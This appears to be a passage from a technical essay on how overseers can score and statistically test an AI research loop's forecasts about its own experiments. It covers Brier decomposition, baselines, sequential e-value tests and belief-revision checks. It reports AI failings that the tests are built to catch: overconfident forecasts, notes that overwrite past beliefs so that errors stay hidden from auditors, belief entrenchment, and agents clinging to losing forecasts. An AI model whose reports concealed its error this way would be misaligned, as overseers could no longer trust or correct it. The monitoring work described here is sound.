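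### Splitting the Brier score into parts

You can't tell what went wrong from a Brier score of 0.29 alone. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts, and most of the derivation follows from the proof that the score is proper.

Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k has n_k forecasts of probability P_k, and a fraction o_k of them came true. The algebra above, with o_k in place of q, gives the average Brier score within the group:

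(P_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share n_k/N of the N forecasts. Let ō be the success rate over the whole record. The average of o_k(1 − o_k) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o_k − ō)², because the groups' success rates average to ō. So

Brier score = average of (P_k − o_k)² − average of (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first part is called *reliability*, although a larger value means worse calibration. The second, *resolution*, measures discrimination, and a larger value is better. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on the outcomes.

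The 40-run record has a single group. Its reliability is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, its resolution is 0 and its uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.29. The 0.04 above 0.25 is entirely due to the loop's overconfidence.

A second loop with the same 40 outcomes gave 20 changes a 0.9 probability of working, and 16 of them worked. It gave the other 20 a probability of 0.5, and 4 of them worked.

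| | Always 0.7 | 0.9 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Both loops gave an average probability of 0.7. The second is slightly worse calibrated but far more useful, because anyone who ran only the experiments it rated at 0.9 would have had 16 successes in 20 runs. Its overconfidence is easy to correct by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.5 as 0.2. Reading the first loop's 0.7 as 0.5 would fix its calibration but wouldn't help anyone choose which experiments to run.

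Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that splitting the score into reliability and resolution requires only this kind of correction. Reliability is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the corrected forecasts. Resolution is the Brier score of a constant forecast at the overall success rate minus that of the corrected forecasts. The same subtractions work for the log score and the CRPS.

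The split can fail badly on a short record. If an agent makes 40 forecasts and gives each a different probability, such as 0.71 or 0.68, every group contains one forecast and every o_k is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, as if the loop had sorted successes from failures perfectly. The overseer can pool similar forecasts, but replacing each forecast with its group's average changes the score slightly, so the parts may no longer add up to the original score. Having the agent choose from a few fixed values is simpler but makes its forecasts somewhat less precise.

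### Why one loop's score means little beside another's

A forecaster that predicts the correct overall success rate b for every experiment has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which depends heavily on how often experiments succeed. In Smith's final search, 17 of about 64 evaluated programs improved on the best so far, so a constant forecast at that rate would have scored about 0.195. For Karpathy's 20 improvements in 700 experiments, the score is 0.028. An overseer who compared the two scores would conclude that the second forecaster was much better, even though neither had any information about individual experiments.

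Averaging easy and hard questions together can also give too little credit for skill on the easy ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin tosses and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicted perfectly which of the rare events would happen, but did no better than the base rate on the coin tosses, would score about 0.125, only slightly better than the score of about 0.149 from using the base rate on every question.

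Public forecasting contests try to correct for question difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the benchmark ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. The forecasting platform Metaculus's "peer score" compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the average logarithm for everyone else on the same question. A research loop is usually the only forecaster of its own experiments, so it needs a baseline for comparison in place of other forecasters.

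### Baselines that existed at the time

The comparison with 0.5 was a little unfair to the loop, because nobody knew before the first run that exactly half of the changes would work. A forecaster who said 0.5 out of ignorance was lucky. In Karpathy's run, always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, when 0.028 was possible with no insight.

The *running success rate* doesn't depend on luck of that kind. Before each experiment, it forecasts (successes so far + 1) / (experiments so far + 2). The added 1 and 2 make it start at 0.5 and keep it away from 0 and 1. Here is how it would have done on the 40 runs, along with a forecaster that was certain nothing would ever improve:

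| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop: always 0.7 | 0.290 | 0.780 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Running success rate | 0.262 to 0.270 | 0.734 |
| "No improvement", with certainty | 0.500 | infinite |

The Brier score of the running success rate depends on the order of the outcomes. It is lowest if all the successes, or all the failures, come first, and highest if the two alternate. The log score is the same in any order. Either way, the running success rate beats the loop using only information that the loop also had. (Whether 40 runs are enough to rule out bad luck is a matter for significance tests.)

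The success rate over the whole run can be a weak baseline if success gets harder. In Smith's final search, the best score came at around the fiftieth of 500 agent sessions. A loop could look skilful against the whole-run rate just by lowering its forecasts once the successes dried up, because the early successes still inflate that rate. Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with whatever people would use without it, including any obvious trend. In the paper's example, a set of seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures had a CRPS of 0.138 °C. A forecast based on the long-run record scored 0.22, but a simple one based on the previous summer scored 0.18, so about half of the apparent advantage disappeared. For a research loop, the success rate over the last 20 or 30 experiments would be a reasonable equivalent.

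Meteorologists often report the comparison as a *skill score*, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. Against always forecasting 0.5, the 40-run loop has a skill of 1 − 0.29/0.25 = −0.16, or 16% worse than the baseline. The ratio is easy to read, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that it is generally improper. For example, if the overseer computes it separately for each experiment and the baseline forecast is 0.3, the baseline's score is 0.49 after a success and 0.09 after a failure, so the loop's errors count for much more when the change fails. An agent that believed the chance of success was 0.5 would then maximize its expected skill score by reporting about 0.16.

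The incentive to shade fades as the ratio covers more forecasts, but subtracting is safer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the agent's Brier score from the baseline's on the same questions. If the baseline's forecast is fixed beforehand, the agent's report can't affect it, so the difference is still strictly proper.

For metric changes, the simplest baseline is a prediction of no change, and it is hard to beat. In one study by Ning and colleagues, a language model forecast the effects of 144 changes to machine-learning pipelines. Its average error was 0.0837, against 0.0834 for predicting zero every time. But six experiments on a single dataset made up 37% of the model's total error. Without them, the model's error was 0.0550 and the baseline's was 0.0591, so its forecasts had some predictive value. An overseer whose loop works on several metrics should check whether one of them dominates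 the average error.

The matching baseline for direction is to predict "improves" every time. In another study by Ning and colleagues, agents made 111 explicit predictions about direction, 109 of them that the change would help. The agents were right 65 times, while the baseline would have been right 64 times.

### A fresh copy of the same model

None of these baselines shows whether a loop has learned anything from its own experiments. A forecaster might beat the running success rate only because the underlying model was trained on a lot of text about neural networks. To separate that prior knowledge from what the loop has learned, the overseer can start a fresh copy of the same model, give it the current code and the proposed change but none of the loop's notes or history, and lock its forecast alongside the loop's. This takes one extra model call per experiment.

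The closest published comparison comes from the same work by Ning and colleagues, who gave a forecaster the state of an experiment and the planned change, with or without an explanation of why the change should help. On 72 experiments with molecular toxicity data, the forecaster's average error was 0.0206 without the explanation and 0.0204 with it. This result suggests that a loop shouldn't be assumed to beat its fresh copy, but it doesn't settle the question because it tests a single explanation rather than the memory of a long search.

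The fresh copy isn't given the success rate of the loop's changes, so it may be overconfident. This could make the loop look better for a reason unrelated to understanding the experiments. The overseer could give the copy the running success rate, or use Murphy's method to split both Brier scores into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Both forecasters predict the same outcomes, so the uncertainty term is the same for both and the scores differ only in reliability and resolution.

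Suppose the loop produced the 40 forecasts of 0.7 and its fresh copy produced the record of 0.9s and 0.5s. The copy's Brier score would be better by 0.08, because it would gain 0.09 in resolution and lose 0.01 in reliability. The overseer would have good reason to suspect the loop's notes, since the same model could tell promising changes from poor ones only when it hadn't read the notes. The comparison is cleanest if neither set of forecasts determines which experiments run.

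## Adding up the scores and testing them while the loop runs

The 40-run loop scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, but even a good forecaster can score badly by chance. To tell overconfidence from bad luck, an overseer has to add up the forecasts and outcomes and calculate how often a calibrated loop would do this badly. The answer depends on whether the overseer checked the total once, at a time chosen beforehand, or kept checking it throughout the night.

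### The running total

The *cumulative prequential score* is the sum of the scores of all the forecasts so far. The loop forecasts each outcome once, using only what it knew beforehand. With the log score, as noted earlier, this total is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. The reason is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

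Each factor on the right is the forecaster's probability for one outcome, given the earlier ones. The negative logarithm of the product is the sum of the log scores. As Dawid points out in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, an overseer can therefore compare two probability models by their predictions without assuming that either is true.

The running success rate is a good example, because it makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the first three runs are a success, a failure and a success. The running rate gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, whose product is 1/12. The Bayesian calculation for the whole sequence averages θ²(1 − θ) over all success rates θ, which also gives 1/12. This average depends only on the number of successes and failures, so their order didn't affect this baseline's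 log score.

The total is also a code length. A code can give likely messages short descriptions and unlikely ones long descriptions, and the best length for a message of probability P is −log₂ P bits. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents a theory of learning that Jorma Rissanen built on this fact. In this theory, any regularity in data can be used to describe the data more briefly, so the more a learner can compress the data, the more it has learned. In Grünwald's example, a sequence of fair coin tosses can't be compressed, but a random sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s can, and 10,000 of its symbols need only about 7,200 bits.

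The table gives the number of bits it takes to send the outcomes of the 40 runs to someone who can reproduce each forecaster's probabilities. The first row is for the second loop from the discussion of Murphy's decomposition.

| Forecaster | Total log score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.5 | 35.7 |
| Always 0.5 | 40.0 |
| Running success rate | 42.4 |
| Always 0.7 | 45.0 |

Writing the outcomes as 40 zeros and ones takes 40 bits, so the loop's forecasts of 0.7 made the record longer than it would have been with no forecasts. Having to estimate the success rate, which was about a half, from the outcomes added 2.4 bits to the running rate's total. The simplest version of Rissanen's principle counts such bits separately, by adding the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data described with its help. A cumulative score already includes them, through the forecaster's early mistakes.

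Cross-validation, the usual way to test a predictive model, hides some of the data, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden part, then repeats with other parts hidden. It would let Friday's experiments help predict Monday's. It also makes the errors correlated, because each outcome helps predict the others. Suppose 20 of the 40 runs succeeded, and an overseer forecasts each run from the success rate of the other 39. Every success gets a forecast of 19/39 and every failure gets 20/39, so all 40 forecasts lean slightly the wrong way. In a prequential score, an earlier outcome can help predict a later one but not the reverse, and Dawid notes that this leaves the assessments uncorrelated.

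### A test for one look at the record

In 1993 Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid published a test of whether a sequence of forecasts is consistent with its outcomes. In its simplest form, it compares the number of successes with the number that the forecasts implied:

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the forecast for run i and xᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the forecasts are right, Z behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 40-run record had 20 successes where the forecasts implied 28, so

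Z = (20 − 28) / √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3) = −8 / 2.90 = −2.76.

The normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.3% for a value this low. With only 40 runs the approximation is slightly off, and the exact probability is 0.6% if the loop's 0.7 predictions are well calibrated. Both probabilities are low enough to make bad luck a poor explanation.

The 1993 test works for a research loop even though each forecast depends on earlier results and each experiment builds on earlier edits. An older test implicitly assumed that the forecasts were independent of one another, according to *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011). The 1993 test doesn't need that assumption. If pᵢ is the right probability given everything the loop knew before run i, then the error xᵢ − pᵢ has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier. This makes the running sum of the errors a *martingale*.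 Earlier errors can affect the size of later ones but not their expected value, so the errors are uncorrelated and their variances add up to Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A central limit theorem for martingales then implies that Z is approximately normal.

The version of the theorem that Lai and colleagues use requires the average variance per forecast to converge to a fixed positive number. A hundred forecasts of 0.01 have a total variance of only about 1, so a single unexpected success can move Z a long way.

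The test measures only average calibration. The loop that forecast 0.9 or 0.5 gets a Z of −3.07, slightly worse than the first loop's, although its forecasts are far more useful. A loop can also get a Z of zero by making errors that cancel. For example, if it gives 20 changes a 0.9 chance and 14 work, then gives 20 others a 0.3 chance and 10 work, the forecasts imply 24 successes in total, which matches the actual number.

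The full version of the test deals with this by weighting each error. The overseer can choose any weights that depend only on information from before the run, such as 1 for forecasts above 0.5 and 0 for the rest. In the example, that leaves 14 successes against an expected 18, for a Z of −2.98. Dawid's slides give a more elaborate rule, which selects days that follow two rainy days in a row and have a forecast below 0.5. An auditor who suspected that a loop gets reckless after failures could similarly select the runs that follow two failed changes. Choosing the selection rule after seeing the outcomes would invalidate the test.

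### Checking after every run

The 0.6% figure holds only if the overseer decided beforehand to test the record after 40 runs. Most people running a loop overnight would instead check Z whenever they had a moment, and stop the loop if it looked bad.

Suppose a loop gives every change a 0.7 chance of success and is perfectly calibrated, and the overseer raises an alarm if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Those limits are meant to give a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the overseer checks only once, after run 40, the exact rate is 5.6%. If the overseer checks after every run from the tenth to the fortieth and stops at the first alarm, the rate is 21%. The rate keeps rising with more runs, and an overseer who never stops checking is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

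Waiting until the planned end of a test can also hide a bias. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who updates a model and plans to test it after a year. Halfway through, the forecasts look strongly biased. A classical test at that point is invalid because the data prompted it. But if the forecaster waits and the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the forecasts may look fine over the full year.

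### Betting against the forecasts

Arnold and colleagues use a method that allows continuous checking. A hypothetical sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the loop's forecasts at the odds those forecasts imply. If the forecasts are right, the sceptic's expected wealth never grows. If the sceptic becomes rich, something is probably wrong with the forecasts.

Before each run, the sceptic names a rival probability q for success. Wealth is multiplied by q/p if the change works and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it fails. If p is the right probability, the expected multiplier is

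p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Statisticians call a nonnegative quantity an *e-value* if its expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The sceptic's wealth is an e-value after every run, and it remains one however the sceptic decides when to stop. By *Ville's inequality*, if the forecasts are right, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the sceptic plans to quit on reaching $20. If the wealth reached $20 more than 5% of the time, its expected final value would exceed $1, which is impossible in a fair game. So an overseer can check after every run and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

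Against a forecast of 0.7, a sceptic who always bets on q = 0.5 multiplies wealth by 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 after a success and by 0.5/0.3 = 1.667 after a failure. A second sceptic has no fixed opinion and uses the running success rate as q. Here is how both would do if the first five runs went as shown:

| Run | Outcome | Wealth betting on 0.5 | Running rate before the run | Wealth betting on the running rate |
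|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 | Success | 1.19 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 3 | Failure | 1.98 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 4 | Failure | 3.31 | 0.40 | 2.65 |
| 5 | Success | 2.36 | 0.33 | 1.26 |

After all 40 runs, the first sceptic has $32.70, whatever order the outcomes came in, which is enough for an alarm. The second has only $6.36. If the loop kept saying 0.7 and succeeding half the time, the second sceptic would pass $20 somewhere between run 50 and run 60. The first sceptic did better because it had the right suspicion before the night began. An overseer who picked q = 0.5 after seeing the results couldn't count the winnings as evidence.

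Being able to check at any time also makes the test less sensitive. An e-value of 32.7 is equivalent to a p-value of at most 1/32.7, or about 3%, compared with 0.6% for the single look at run 40. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for a loop that someone may need to stop at any hour.

The second sceptic's wealth equals the probability that the running rate gave to the whole sequence divided by the probability that the loop gave it, so it doubles with every bit of description length the running rate saves. The totals of 42.4 and 45.0 bits differ by 2.67 before rounding, which makes the wealth 2 to the power 2.67, or 6.36. Dixit and Martin (2024), in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion*, trace the idea of building such a probability from one-step predictions to Wald in 1947 and to Dawid and Rissanen in 1984. They also stress that the test stays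 valid even if the investigator looks at the data when deciding whether to stop.

An overseer who is unsure what to suspect can split the dollar between several sceptics, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. A sceptic who stakes everything on one outcome, such as a change failing, goes broke if that outcome doesn't happen and can never detect anything again. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by keeping part of the money out of each bet, with a larger share held back early on.

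Arnold and colleagues' own tests are for forecasts of a number, such as a change in the metric. They convert each result to z, the forecast probability of a lower value, so a result at the forecast median has z = 0.5. If the forecaster is calibrated, the z values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast distributions are too narrow, too many z values land near 0 or 1, and the sceptic can bet on that. One suitable bet multiplies wealth by 1/(π√(z(1 − z))), which is 1.87 at z = 0.97 and 0.64 at the median. Arnold and colleagues fit the shape of the bet to the earlier z values, so the sceptic learns what kind of error the forecaster makes. An 80% interval is simpler to test, because the result landing inside it is an event with a forecast probability of 0.8.

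### Comparing two forecasters

The calibration test gave −2.76, which is evidence that the loop is overconfident, but the same record doesn't yet show that a baseline is better. The loop's Brier score was 0.04 worse than that of always forecasting 0.5. A formula from Lai and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 ± 0.062 for this difference, which includes zero.

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The calibration test checks whether the success rate could be 0.7, but a forecast of 0.7 only needs a true rate above 0.6 to have a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.5. Twenty successes in 40 runs would be unlikely at a rate of 0.7 but fairly plausible at a rate just above 0.6.

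Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, show how to make the comparison while checking continuously. They make no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, which may even depend on the forecasts. For the Brier score, their measure of evidence is

E = exp(λS − ψ(λ)V), with ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ)/4.

S is the baseline's total advantage over the loop so far. V measures how much the individual differences vary around guesses made before each outcome. The simplest choice is to guess zero every time, which makes V the sum of the squared differences. The overseer chooses λ, the size of the bet, from between 0 and 0.5. The term with ψ is a penalty that keeps the expected value of E at or below 1 if the baseline is no better than the loop on average.

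A failed change adds 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 to S, and a successful one subtracts 0.16. With λ = 0.3, each failure multiplies E by 1.070 and each success multiplies it by 0.951. After 40 runs, E is 1.42, which is hardly any evidence. If the pattern continued, E would reach 20 after about 340 runs.

Choe and Ramdas also turn this into a *confidence sequence*, a running interval for the average difference in score between two forecasters that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true average at every moment at once. They tried it on forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers for 25,165 Major League Baseball games. The interval showed Vegas ahead from about the 10,000th game.

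*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) describes an earlier test that uses a simpler bet. On the 40-run record, one version would multiply the evidence by 1.25 after each failure and by 0.833 after each success, ending at 2.3. However, it tests the stronger hypothesis that the baseline is no better than the loop in any single experiment. Choe and Ramdas object that rejecting this hypothesis may mean very little. In their example, one forecaster is slightly better every seventh day and much worse on the other six. A powerful test would reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, and a careless reader might conclude that it is better overall.

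They accept the stronger hypothesis when the same person produces both sets of forecasts and one set uses more information. A loop and a fresh copy of its model are close to that case, because the loop has everything the copy has plus its notes. The loop should therefore do at least as well every time, and evidence that the copy did better on even some experiments would be worth investigating. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the same methods to more than two forecasters, so an overseer could use them to compare the loop, the copy and the running success rate at once. The methods also work with the CRPS.

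### Parallel runs and related experiments

All of this assumes that each outcome is available before the loop makes its next forecast. If four agents work in parallel, the loop may have only the result of run 1 when it forecasts run 5. The sceptic then can't simply multiply the bets together, because good forecasts made at the same time can still have related errors.

Arnold and colleagues handle the delay by splitting the forecasts into separate streams. With four runs open at a time, runs 1, 5, 9 and so on form one stream, runs 2, 6, 10 and so on form another, and within a stream each outcome arrives before the next forecast. The sceptic bets separately in each stream and averages the four fortunes. Averaging breaks the guarantee for continuous checking, so the alarm threshold has to rise. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) multiplies the usual threshold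 by e × ln k (e is about 2.718) when outcomes arrive k steps later. For four steps, the threshold rises from $20 to about $75.

This penalty is severe. If the 40 runs split into four streams of ten, each with five successes, the sceptic who bets on 0.5 ends with $2.39 instead of $32.70, and needs $75. A research loop may do better to avoid the delay. The process that resolves the forecasts can hold finished results and release them one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand, and the loop can record a new forecast for each run just before seeing its result. The original forecasts stay in the record because they show what the loop predicted when it chose the experiments.

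Related experiments cause the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose the loop proposes four versions of one idea at once, gives each a 0.7 chance of success, and all four always succeed or fail together. Forty runs then contain only ten independent results. The standard deviation of the number of successes doubles, and Z falls from −2.76 to −1.38, which is unremarkable. The overseer should count such a batch as one forecast.

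If the loop runs the four versions one after another, no correction is needed. A sensible forecaster would lower its probability for the second version after seeing the first fail. A loop that keeps forecasting 0.7 is making a real mistake, which should be counted each time.

### How many forecasts are enough

For the calibration test, the number depends on how wrong the loop is. The table gives the approximate number of 0.7 forecasts needed for an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a single check at the end:

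| How often the 0.7s come true | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 |
| 60% | 136 |
| 65% | 534 |

Overconfidence as large as that in the 40-run record is detectable in one night, while a small bias may take a week to detect at a hundred runs a night.

A small improvement over a good baseline takes longer to demonstrate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many resolved predictions an agent needs in their contest, where the baseline is the market price. If the agent forecasts p and the baseline forecasts b for an event with probability q, the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². They assume that the events are independent, that q averages one half and that the agent's forecasts differ from the market's by 0.15. At the same 5% significance level and 80% power as in the table, the agent then needs about 0.139 divided by the square of its edge (its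 average improvement in Brier score) in resolved predictions. An edge of 0.02 requires 348 and an edge of 0.01 requires 1,392.

They then ran five leading models for 50 rounds, or about 350 predictions each. The best model's edge was 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036, so even that many predictions weren't enough to show that it had beaten the market.

An estimate of 350 predictions is a reasonable guide for research loops, although successive edits to one training script are less independent than markets on cryptocurrency and football, which raises the number needed. Fixing the difference between the forecasts at 0.15 overstates the number needed when the edge is small. If the agent is well calibrated, its expected edge is the average squared difference between its forecasts and the baseline's. An edge of 0.005 then implies a typical difference of only about 0.07, and the agent needs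 roughly 1,200 predictions, not the 5,567 calculated with a difference of 0.15. If an agent's forecasts do differ from the baseline's by 0.15 and its edge is only 0.005, most of that difference is noise.

Karpathy's loop would produce 350 forecasts in three or four nights, but a loop whose experiments each take a day would need almost a year. By then the overseer may have changed the model or the prompt several times, so the total would combine forecasts from several different setups. A moving window over recent runs would reduce this mixing but contain fewer forecasts. For slow loops, the realistic aim is to detect gross overconfidence, and a few dozen forecasts are enough for that.

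## How updating can hide systematic error

The tests so far assume that the overseer has the loop's locked forecasts. Suppose instead that the loop from the 40-run example keeps only a notebook of its current probability estimates. Before each run, it writes down a 0.7 chance that the change will improve the metric. After the run, it replaces the 0.7 with 1 if the change worked or 0 if it didn't. By morning the notebook holds 20 ones and 20 zeros that match the outcomes, so its Brier score is 0, while the locked forecasts have a Brier score of 0.29.

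A loop that picked its forecasts at random would also finish with a perfect notebook, so the notebook's score is no evidence of how well a loop forecasts. More realistic notes would contain a lesson, such as "about half of these changes work". On the same 40 runs, that lesson has a Brier score of 0.25, which is still better than 0.29, but an auditor who read it could not tell that the loop had been overconfident all night.

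Updating hides the error only when the new belief overwrites the old one. If the loop writes the new belief on a new line and leaves the old one alone, the auditor can subtract the old belief from the new one. The difference is a *revision*, and here it is +0.3 after each success and −0.7 after each failure. The average revision over the 40 runs is −0.2, so the loop was too optimistic by 0.2 on average.

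### What revisions should look like

A rational forecaster expects its own revisions to average zero. If the loop expects its forecast to end up at 0.5 on average, it should forecast 0.5 now. Probability theorists call this the *martingale property*. A closely related argument showed that the running sum of errors in the calibration test is a martingale.

Suppose an agent gives a change a 0.7 chance and plans a short pilot run first. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the pilot goes well, which would raise its probability to 0.9, and a 40% chance that the pilot goes badly, which would lower it to 0.4. The average of the two later probabilities is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the agent's numbers fit together. If a bad pilot would take it down to 0.2, the average would be 0.62, and 0.62 is what it should say before the pilot. (People often put the property as "you can't predict the direction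 of your own revisions", which isn't quite right. In the first case an upward revision is more likely than a downward one, but the downward one is larger.)

For beliefs that end at 0 or 1, the average revision adds nothing to the significance test on the 40 runs, because it is the total error divided by 40. It is more useful for beliefs that no single result can settle, such as "this family of optimisers suits small models". Such a hypothesis may never be settled, but the agent's probability for it changes after every experiment, and an auditor who has kept every past value can test the changes.

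A good calibration record doesn't guarantee sensible revisions. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) shows this for conformal prediction, a popular method that turns any model's outputs into ranges that contain the result at a guaranteed rate if the method's assumptions hold. But a forecaster generally can't treat these ranges as beliefs and update them consistently as new data arrive.

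Sensible-looking revisions don't guarantee a good prediction record. A loop that always assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.7, regardless of the evidence, has an average revision of zero. Tests on revisions can reveal bad updating, but a loop can pass them by never updating.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turned the martingale property into a test of how much beliefs move. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. The uncertainty in a probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a Bayesian forecaster, who updates by the laws of probability, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

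To prove the equality, suppose a belief moves from p to a later value q whose average is p. The expected movement is the average of (q − p)², which equals the average of q² minus p². The expected reduction in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²). Because the average of q is p, this also equals the average of q² minus p². Over several revisions, the equality holds at each step and therefore for the totals.

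Suppose an agent's probability for the optimiser hypothesis goes 0.7, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.7. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, but the agent ends as uncertain as it began, which suggests that it overreacts to each result. If the probability instead climbs 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, movement is only 0.04 while uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by 0.16, which suggests that the agent underreacts. A good forecaster could produce either path by luck, so the auditor needs to average over many hypotheses.

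In the 40-run record, each belief moves once, from 0.7 to 0 or 1, so movement equals the Brier score, 0.29. Uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0, so movement exceeds the drop in uncertainty by 0.08. For a single forecast p with outcome y, this excess simplifies to (y − p)(1 − 2p). The second factor is zero when p is 0.5, so the comparison can't detect even a large bias in forecasts of 0.5.

| Record of 40 forecasts | Average revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
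|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.7, 20 succeed | −0.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| All 0.5, 20 succeed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All 0.5, 32 succeed | +0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.7 and half 0.3, 10 of each succeed | 0 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The loop in the third row was far too pessimistic, but only the average revision shows it. In the last row, the forecasts were too extreme in both directions, so the errors cancel in the average revision but add up in the movement. An auditor should run both tests, since they take a few lines of code.

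### Language models that talk themselves into it

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the martingale property to language models. They had six models reason about three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from a Reddit forum called ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1 at each stage. They then fitted a line,

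revision = slope × earlier belief + intercept,

and called the slope the *Martingale Score*. It should be zero. A positive slope means that the models tended to move further towards whichever side they already favoured, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. If a slope of 0.037 compounded over ten steps, the gap between a high belief and a low one would grow by about 44%. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average slope, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Debate between two copies of the same model seemed to work better, at least for forecasts, where none of the 18 slopes was statistically significant.

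Noise in the judge's ratings probably didn't create the result, because random errors push the slope down. If the judge rates the first belief too high by accident, the next revision looks too low. Forecasting set-ups with slopes further from zero also tended to be less accurate, as measured by Brier scores, although He and colleagues say they did not show the same link for paper reviews.

The score is of limited use for grading a research loop. The models in these experiments could only think harder, not look for new evidence, whereas a loop revises its beliefs because an experiment has finished. All six models are also old now. In addition, the slope can't detect a bias that is the same at every level of confidence. If a loop's forecasts are all 0.2 too high, the whole error goes into the intercept. The 40 forecasts of 0.7 have no slope at all, because fitting a line requires at least two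 different starting beliefs.

The sign of the slope can also mislead. The loop that forecast 0.9 or 0.5 had success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, so its average revisions were −0.1 and −0.3 and its slope was +0.5. Its forecasts were too high and too close together, but it wasn't entrenched. A positive slope indicates entrenchment only when the later belief is another opinion. When the later belief is the actual outcome, a positive slope means the forecaster should have put its forecasts for good and bad changes further apart.

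Another check that needs no outcomes is whether forecasts are consistent with each other. In FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a model reviewed each agent's forecasts for implausible combinations, such as an 8% chance that Russia invades some European country besides Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts don't break the laws of probability, but they imply that any such invasion would very likely include Austria. The model then corrected the forecasts, and the size of its corrections measured the inconsistency. Across nine agents and 1,430 questions, the agents' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. The corrections improved all nine Brier scores, but by at most about 0.003. An auditor could run the same check on a loop's notes and forecasts, but FutureSearch points out that an agent that answers 50% to everything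 would pass it perfectly.

### Agents that cling to their first forecasts

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on agents that do receive new information. It gave agents 330 questions about events between January and March 2026 and released news articles to them one simulated day at a time. The agents could search the articles, revise any forecast and see the answers as questions resolved. For each question, they could spread their probability over up to five possible answers. A fully confident right answer scored 1, a fully confident wrong one −1, and no forecast 0.

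To compare how well agents update, Goel and colleagues started them all from the bad forecasts of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts over the three months. No agent's score reached zero, so all of them would have scored higher by withdrawing every forecast on the first day. Their negative scores were visible to them as questions resolved. The same agents had reached positive scores when they started from their own forecasts, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the result.

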